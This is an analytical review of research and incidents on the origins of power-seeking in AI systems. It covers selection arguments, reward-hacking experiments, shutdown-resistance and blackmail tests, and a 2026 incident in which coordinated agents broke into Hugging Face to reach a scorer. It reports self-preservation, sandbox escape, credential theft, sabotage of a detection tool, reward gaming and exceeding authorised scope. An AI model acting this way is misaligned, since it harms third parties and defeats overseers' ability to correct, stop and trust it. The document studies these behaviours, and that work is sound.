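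Researchers can also reward power directly. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents learned to maximise "empowerment", roughly the amount of control they have over what happens next. In Crafter, a game about gathering, building and fighting, they collected resources, made tools and learned to avoid or kill enemies, since dying would end their control. So learning algorithms can produce power-seeking when it is rewarded. But a reward for control is very different from a reward for passing software tests, and the experiment doesn't show how often the second kind of reward favours power.

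### Is competition a form of natural selection?

The comparison so far covers only training runs. Companies and customers also choose between finished models, and Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this puts AI under natural selection. If he is right, the evolution-only reading fails because its second line, that natural selection did not produce AI systems, is false.

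Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's principle that natural selection takes place wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These three conditions don't require genes, so Hendrycks can apply them to web browsers. Chrome added features that users liked and spread, Internet Explorer kept failing on newer websites and died out, and Microsoft based a later browser on the same technology as Chrome.

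AI systems plausibly meet all three conditions. Companies build different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. New models reuse the designs, data and training tasks of old ones, so they resemble their predecessors even when developers train them from scratch. People adopt and imitate some models far more than others.

Hendrycks then considers which traits would spread, including being useful and merely seeming useful. If a company can easily switch off one AI system but relies on another so heavily in its daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance, the second is more likely to still be there in five years. Gaining influence and resources also helps a system achieve its owner's goals, which gives the owner a reason to keep it and others a reason to copy it.

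One firm might tell its AI agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous firm might tell them not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options, so they will sometimes do better, and Hendrycks expects competition to push other firms to loosen their rules too. As evidence that developers already put performance ahead of caution, he compares Deep Blue with later AI systems. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used rules that people could inspect, while the later systems learn for themselves in ways their own developers don't fully understand.

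He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that their behavior will spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. He compares them to male lions, which often kill other males' cubs. This makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs wouldn't last long, because the genes of less kind lions would spread faster.

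The argument doesn't depend on training creating a drive for power. A system that sought power only because it had worked out that power would help its owner could spread in the same way.

### Breeders instead of nature

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are a bare minimum, and that processes meeting them can have very different results.

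According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a process can be more or less Darwinian. In a clear case, such as the evolution of most animals, offspring differ from their parents by small, undirected changes and inherit only from those parents. AI development is less Darwinian. Developers often make large changes at once or design something from scratch, and they borrow freely from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. Tangled descent doesn't by itself rule out evolution, since bacteria swap genes too, but it makes selection less effective at building up a trait within one line.

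Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI development and natural evolution is that intelligent agents direct AI development. Engineers influence which new variants appear, because they have some idea of what a change will do. Engineers and their customers also decide which variants survive, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters more than the influence over which ones appear.

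Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say he shows that AI development meets a minimal definition, which also covers a farmer breeding sheep, but bases his prediction that AI will be selfish on what happens when no one chooses which variants reproduce. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether AI development meets the minimal definition, but they consider it crucial to predicting which traits will evolve.

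The main example is dogs, which meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their temperament and have different numbers of puppies. Yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, because a dog that attacks someone is likely to be killed or kept from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which models to build and release. People also generally try to get rid of any models that seem deceitful or domineering.

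The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of the three conditions, can represent both sides. It gives the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, say 1 for a model that takes access nobody gave it and 0 for one that doesn't. Each model has w successors, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with the trait have more successors. Δz is the difference in z between a model and its successors, so the fraction containing it reflects whatever developers change as they build new versions.

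Suppose half of all models take extra access. Each of these has three successors because it gets more done, while each of the others has two. If successors always resemble their predecessors, the share that takes extra access rises from 50% to 60% in one generation, as Hendrycks would predict. But if developers train the tendency out of a quarter of the successors that would have had it, the share falls to 45%. It also falls if developers catch and scrap more than a third of the models that take extra access. These numbers are invented, but the equation shows that Lewontin's conditions can hold in full while power-seeking dies out.

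Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich reject the prediction that selection among AI systems will produce an instinct for seeking power. But their paper sets aside instrumental convergence, so it gives no reason to expect that a domesticated system won't reason its way to seeking power.

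### Would competition let developers be choosy?

Developers who know exactly which traits they want in an AI might still release a worse one because a competitor is about to release its own. Boudry and Friederich answer that other dangerous technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, although critics had expected competition to lower its standards.

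Competition can favour safety when customers want it, as airline passengers do because a crash would harm them. But if an AI agent uses somebody else's computer without permission, the customer may get the work back sooner and never hear about it. The harm falls on a third party, as it does when a factory pollutes a river, so the market rewards the overreach unless the victim, a regulator or the developer steps in.

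Boudry and Friederich consider two other reasons AI might be harder to control. First, it can be used for almost anything, so regulators can't list every way it might fail, unlike with a reactor. Second, its inner workings are obscure. To the first, they reply that wide use brings many kinds of testing and regulation, none of which favours an instinct to dominate. To the second, they make the same comparison with breeders as Boudry's later essay, but admit that breeders sometimes got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

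Recent events give some support to each side. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing more training tasks than it could check, which is roughly the pressure Hendrycks describes. It then froze changes to those tasks for about a month. After the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, and OpenAI says its pause significantly delayed its research. So competition didn't prevent either company from slowing down, although the longest delays came only after the break-ins.

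Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one scenario. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, like computer viruses, and competed for money and computing time, they would have "gone feral". Selection could then favour whatever kept them running and spreading, including dominance and resistance to being switched off. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry says that Hendrycks's paper made him take such scenarios more seriously, while Friederich now worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other dangers.

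They add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. That seems right, but the dog example was reassuring because *people* did the choosing. If AI systems choose their successors, the result depends on the goals those systems already have.

### What a breeder doesn't see

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Charles Darwin wrote that people can select only on "external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. The same limit applies to AI. Boudry observes that animals keep some of their wild behavior even after thousands of years of domestication. Dogs still bite occasionally, and cattle kick and bleat when distressed.

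An AI system could even hide the traits a breeder would select against, as Alex does in Cotra's scenario. Boudry and Friederich agree that an already selfish system would do this, but reply that the objection is circular because it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if each generation became slightly more selfish and the developers never reacted effectively.

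The charge of circularity is fair if concealment is supposed to produce the selfishness. It is much weaker if training has already produced a preference for access by rewarding access on some tasks, because concealment then only has to protect that preference. Whether we call the process Darwinian doesn't matter much to anyone harmed by it, as Boudry and Friederich more or less concede.

A tendency can also go unnoticed without being concealed, because it appears only in situations that nobody tests. The great majority of the alignment training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that this had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but wasn't enough once the models acted through tools. Anthropic says it has since changed its safety training, including the tasks and rewards it uses in reinforcement learning.

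In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a more extreme case. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments (simulated workplaces with scored tasks), chosen because a model could cheat in them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and stole credentials to get an answer key. But when there was no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, it appeared aligned. The researchers say that normal tests of behaviour would barely have revealed the problem.

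This is strong evidence that a model can pass inspection while keeping a dangerous tendency. It is weaker evidence about drives for power, because Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task. It took access because that led to a high score, which looks like reasoned power-seeking.

Cheating in training doesn't always spread this far, either. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding environments that allowed cheating. Both learned to cheat and also cheated in quite different environments, but neither developed the more serious misbehaviour.

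### What developers say about their training environments

The most direct evidence that training can reward unauthorised access comes from OpenAI, which asked an agent in training to recreate a piece of software. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original software, copied that into its submission and received a high reward. In a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour.

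So the third line of the training reading is true of at least some tasks. But in these cases the access was immediately useful for the task at hand, whereas ancestral rank brought benefits for decades. Training is therefore less likely than ancestral life to favour accumulating power in general.

Anthropic identifies two kinds of faulty environment as unusually large causes of misbehaviour: those where a model can cheat, and those where it can succeed only by cheating. Impossible tasks have the same flaw as Boudry's shutdown clause. Honest work gets no reward, so training favours any trick that the grader sometimes misses. As with the shutdown clause, the remedy is to reward the system for stopping and reporting that the task is broken.

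OpenAI is now using graders of this kind more. They score how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished, and reward it for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The company is also building environments that teach models to stay within their task and permissions even after they find exposed passwords. Nothing in ancestral life rewarded people so directly for passing up an advantage.

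How well this works depends on the judges. During its month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using, for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty set-up, and brought them back only once they were fixed. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

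A later assessment by Anthropic gives some evidence on the other side. Across five models, a classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes because the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. The most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check. But the rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests the environments weren't directly rewarding this. In a separate test, adding more alignment environments reduced the behaviour.

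Those figures cover many behaviors that have little to do with power, such as guessing an answer or inventing an excuse to give up. A few episodes were more relevant. In some faulty tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the intended solution wasn't available, and the model tried large numbers of passwords.

No developer appears to have published the share of training tasks where extra access or resources raise the score, which is the figure that would help most. Anthropic's 10% covers every kind of fault, and OpenAI's account of its training run leaves out how often probing earned a reward. Neither company's account includes the size of the penalties for exceeding permissions or the proportion of offences that graders miss. In the earlier example with invented numbers, training favoured collecting resources everywhere even if it helped in only one task in seven, but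 outsiders can't tell whether real training is above or below any such threshold.

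## Where does power-seeking behaviour in current language models come from?

Developers haven't published how often training rewards models for gaining extra access, but other researchers can study how the finished models behave. In tests, some models have blackmailed a fictional manager or kept working after a shutdown notice. In July 2026, some broke into another company's systems. None of this proves that training gave them a drive for power, because at least four sources could produce the same behaviour.

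One source is imitation of the pretraining text. The people who wrote it want money, rank and survival, and they also write stories in which machines want these things. A model that acquires these desires from the text would have motives that evolved in humans, even though the model itself did not evolve.

Reinforcement learning could also have trained the model to seek power because doing so earned reward, as in the example about collecting resources. Or the model might have no lasting tendency to seek power, and instead work out each time that power would help with the goal in its prompt.

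The last candidate explanation is role-play. A prompt about a secret affair and a shutdown at five o'clock reads like a thriller, and a model trained to continue text may write the next scene. Role-play, like imitation, draws on the text the model was trained on, but the behaviour depends on the scenario in the prompt, whereas a motive the model had absorbed should also appear in routine office work.

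| Source | When the behaviour should appear | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | before any reinforcement learning | different pretraining text |
| Compiled strategy | during reinforcement learning on tasks where power pays | different rewards, but not learning that power is now useless |
| Reasoning from the goal | once the model can plan well enough | a different goal, or a clear instruction that the model cares about |
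| Role-play | in scenarios that suggest a plot | a plainer scenario |

Pretraining and reinforcement learning can combine to produce this behaviour. Reinforcement learning might strengthen a character that the model learned in pretraining, which is roughly what Amodei describes when he writes about personas.

### What models have read

The cleanest test of imitation is to change the pretraining text and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, training four fairly small models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

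The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action offered something useful for almost any goal, such as resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The table gives the share of bad choices, first for questions that matched the invented documents and then for questions that didn't.

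| Pretraining text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the bad action half the time, so a rate of 45% is no evidence that a model is inclined to seek power. But the differences between models are good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects these choices. Reinforcement learning can't explain the differences, because none of these models had been trained with it.

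Part of the effect survived further training on example conversations and human preferences. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The extra stories about bad AI did no lasting harm, and after the further training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one.

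However, this experiment varied only what the models read about AI. The filtered text still contained plenty of writing about human ambition, and the filtered model still made bad choices in 22% to 31% of cases. Those choices could reflect human motives or just the mistakes of a small model. Evolved motives could plausibly pass to AI through text, but Tice and colleagues didn't test this.

A model can learn to defend its own existence by copying examples in its training data. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training models on single answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one answer, a model asked whether it is alive says that it isn't alive biologically, then explains what would be lost if someone replaced it. An automated auditor then talked to the trained models in 36 new scenarios, for up to eight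 turns each. Self-preservation was strongest in models whose training answers gave the AI a personal stake in continuing. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10, the model argued openly for staying in operation but did not refuse or deceive.

Imitation is enough to produce this kind of talk, since no reward for survival was involved. It is harder to say whether imitation also produces it in commercial models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained how the model could describe itself reduced it in most of them. The paper interprets the language as an echo of how humans talk about survival. That may be right, but a model playing a part would respond to these prompts in the same way.

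### Does reinforcement learning add to it?

If reinforcement learning trains power-seeking into models, models that have had more reinforcement learning should seek power more. Yufei He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* with a benchmark of 76 tasks about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning showed more of this behaviour than models tuned mainly to human preferences. But the models also differed in size, data and developer, any of which could explain the gap.

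Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided that problem by following a single open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its reinforcement learning used tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model's developers released copies saved at many points during training. The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks and had another language model judge the answers.

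| Stage of training | Answers judged to show power-seeking or related behaviour |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a fall. But most of the rise happened before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is well above the figures for the copies of the model saved just before and after it. With 76 tasks, each answer moves the figure by 1.3 points. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the peak is weak evidence.

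The fall is better supported. Between the first copy and the last, such answers disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on only three others. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only its first and last copies.

This pattern resembles the two-number example, in which a general tendency to collect resources grew early in training and then shrank, but probably only by coincidence. Collecting resources helped with half the tasks in that example, whereas evading shutdown doesn't help solve equations. The simpler explanation is that this training never rewarded power, so no drive for it developed. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning produces power-seeking whatever the tasks are. It doesn't show what happens when the tasks do reward access, as OpenAI says some of its own did.

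The measurement may also be flawed. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and reasoning models often write longer responses as reinforcement learning goes on. If this one did, some responses from later in training may have ended before the model reached a plan, leaving nothing for the judge to flag.

### Strategies or characters?

Even when reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour worse, it may be drawing out tendencies the model already had. Researchers also disagree about whether it gives models new reasoning skills or only draws out existing ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites work in which reinforcement learning only made a model more likely to use methods it already had, and other work in which long enough training led to new ones.

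There is some direct evidence that language models adopt characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. After training, it referred more often to other characters, including one called "AntiGPT". The researchers had rewarded only the incorrect advice, and adopting a character who gives such advice was apparently an easy way to produce it.

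The most informative experiment on this point comes from Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it deliberately weakened the tool in 12% of attempts.

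In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated nearly all the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Training rewarded the same cheating in both versions, so a habit of cheating instilled by training can't explain the difference. The permission changed what cheating implied about the model. A model that cheats against its developers' wishes may take itself to be a bad character and act like one, drawing on what it learned about bad characters from text.

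That favours imitation as the source, with reinforcement learning as the trigger. But it doesn't always happen, and it didn't in Yudelson and Ivanov's models. Most of the misbehaviour in the Anthropic experiment was sabotage or deceit, which can help an AI gain power but isn't the same as wanting power.

### Playing a part

Several famous stories about power-seeking AI come from tests with very leading prompts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares the stories with the test transcripts. For example, Hinton told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid replacement, and concluded that it really didn't want anyone to shut it down. But in the transcripts, the testers had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, saying "nothing else matters". They had also given it a company email explaining the planned shutdown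 and spelled out how it could copy itself.

When asked about this, Hinton answered with instrumental convergence, the idea that an intelligent enough agent will make survival a subgoal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that humans don't work like that, since someone fetching you a cup of coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further and argues that self-preservation can't be a subgoal, because only a system that has to maintain itself, as a living body does, can care about survival.

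Di Paolo may be right about caring, but Russell's coffee robot doesn't need to care about survival to prevent its own shutdown. Mitchell's reply is stronger, since people have many goals besides coffee and a model may too. But when testers write in the prompt that nothing else matters, they are telling the model to ignore its other goals. Because they supplied both the goal and the script, these transcripts can't show whether the model was reasoning or role-playing.

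Anthropic's tests of "agentic misalignment" are more useful because they varied the scenario. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the best-known version. Claude 4 could learn from fictional company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues, who ran the tests in 2025, tried versions of the scenario on 16 models from several developers, and Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs.

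When the models faced no threat of replacement and their goals did not conflict with the company's, none of them blackmailed anyone. This result is consistent with the models reasoning about how to achieve their goals, since blackmail would have served no purpose, and also with role-play, since there was no plot to act out.

Another version is harder to explain by reasoning. The emails said that the replacement would have the same goal as the current model, so a model that cared only about its assigned goal had little reason to resort to blackmail. Many models still did, though the rates varied widely. Imitation would explain this, since people in stories and in life fight to keep their jobs even when their successor is competent.

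The researchers also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. We would expect the opposite if models misbehaved because they knew they were in a test. But this doesn't rule out role-play entirely, because a model could treat the situation as real as part of its role. A model may also behave better when it recognises a safety test.

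*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not seen its models do this in practice, which is reassuring about how often the circumstances arise. But the explanation that a model was only playing a part is less reassuring than people sometimes suppose, because, as Mitchell herself says, a system with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it is only role-playing.

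### Working past the shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran shutdown tests with a much less dramatic scenario. Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) still managed to continue between 88% and 95% of the time.

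An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task left Grok 4 at 67%. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, its resistance fell to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the original instructions were unclear. They told a model to finish the problems and also to let itself be shut down, but didn't make it obvious how to comply. When the researchers told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance to shutdown disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that someone could wipe it and replace it with a more capable one.

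The last result is the most informative, because a model with a drive to survive should resist more when it learns that it is about to be wiped, and these models stopped resisting. This suggests that they had been trying to finish the assignment and had misjudged which instruction took priority. The evidence here therefore mostly supports the view that the resistance came from reasoning from the assigned goal.

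Grok 4 is harder to explain, because it often continued despite fairly clear instructions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports a suggestion from Palisade's researchers that reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may be partly responsible. A model rewarded only for finishing problems might acquire a drive to finish them. This would be a compiled strategy and could make the model hard to stop, but it wouldn't be a drive for power, because the model would have no reason to resist being stopped once it had no problems left to finish.

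Both sets of tests put the model under threat, whereas *SysAdmin* (2026) covers ordinary computer administration, where extra access is often within reach. An automatic judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of tasks across all models and conditions, and the corrected figures were lower, with 40 confirmed cases. The same test readily detected power-seeking when the researchers directed models towards instrumental goals, so an inability to detect it doesn't explain the low rate.

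An ambitious person in a job like that would show their ambition in more than one task in fifty. The result is good evidence against a strong, general drive for power in the models tested, but weaker evidence against a narrow one, such as a drive that appears only when a task seems impossible.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began with impossible tasks. OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that required them to exploit particular software flaws. The benchmark's creators estimate that around 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

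OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one of those two is Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario about Alex. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), breaks down why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

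| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' records. An AI model classified the motives and the researchers didn't have time to check its work carefully, so the exact numbers could be off.

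The agents broke into another company largely to get past a check they expected the scorer to make. They thought it would read through their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using a check of that kind, and the agents had worked out within hours how to produce answers that would have received full marks.

Role-play explains little of this. The instructions contained no villain or threat and limited the agents to the intended flaw. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

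Much of the agents' behaviour looks like calculation. One agent decided against an experiment on the scorer after estimating that it would matter less than 5% of the time and might carry a 20% risk of ruining the agent's own task. Another, which had directed hundreds of others, joined the attack because it hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it wanted to modify. When its helpers found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in access that no longer helped it, as an agent without a drive for power would, although it may just have run out of budget.

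Other agents deliberated much less. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and many joined whatever work the group was doing without checking whether it served their own task. This looks more like a trained habit. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, and OpenAI has said that training rewarded the main model for probing the limits of its tools. But the investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR had said beforehand that investigations of such incidents should cover this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that one of METR's questions was whether specific reinforcement learning had caused the misbehaviour.

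### A drive for score

The agents may have had a different kind of compiled drive, a desire for a passing score for its own sake. The people running the test wanted to know whether an agent could exploit the flaw, so a pass obtained by fooling the scorer was of no use to them. An agent that cared about their purpose would have reported that its task was impossible. Since reward in training usually follows a passing score, it would be unsurprising if training had made the score a goal.

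The same conduct could come from reasoning, if the agents took "pass this test" to be their assignment. The two explanations predict different behaviour when passing conflicts with what the user wants. Here there was such a conflict, many agents knew it, and they mostly tried to pass anyway. That favours a drive for score, though not overwhelmingly, because a model can also prioritise its instructions wrongly, as in the shutdown tests.

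A drive to raise their own scores can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. Many of these agents had little to lose, since they believed the scorer would reject their work anyway, and one concluded that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". But others shared useful discoveries with no apparent benefit to themselves, and some described their actions as altruistic. Training may also have given them a habit of helping other agents, or they may have picked it up from human writing that praises teamwork.

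Unlike a drive for power, a drive for score gives an agent no reason to take access when no score is at stake. In the earlier inequality, pV + d > c, a drive for score raises V (the value of finishing the task) and leaves d (any liking for access itself) at zero. Suppose that passing is worth 20 to an agent (V), access raises its chance of passing by 0.1 (p), and taking the access has a downside of 1 (c). The expected gain of 2 exceeds the downside, so the agent takes the access. If no score is at stake, it gains nothing from the access and leaves it alone. An agent with a d of 3 would take the access in both cases.

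The model that Qi and colleagues trained to seek reward behaved much like the first agent, since it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. In principle, this makes a drive for score easier to contain, because developers can remove what the model stands to gain. But much useful work involves something that looks like a grader, such as a test suite or a customer's rating. An agent that also cared about its future scores would have a lasting reason to control whatever does the scoring. The agents in July seem to have cared mainly about their current tasks.

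Of the 100 agents, 66 were interested in infrastructure or credentials and 97 in the scorer, so at least 63 were interested in both. We can't tell from these figures whether the agents also wanted access for its own sake. To test this, someone would have to offer them access when there was nothing to score.

Newer models still tend to overreach. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. About a month earlier, OpenAI had described how it was changing its training to prevent such behaviour. The test results show that the problem is hard to remove, but they are compatible with every proposed source of the behaviour except perhaps role-play, and whether they count against role-play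 depends on the test scenarios.

Developers could distinguish these sources much better than outsiders can. They could take a copy of a model saved before reinforcement learning and train it in two ways, once on tasks where extra access often helps and once on tasks where it never does. They would then give both models plainly worded tasks in which extra access is available but useless. If only the first model takes it, reinforcement learning made taking access a habit. If both models take it, and so does the copy from before reinforcement learning, the tendency probably came from pretraining. If neither takes it, but both do as soon as it helps with the task, they are taking access because they reason that it is useful.
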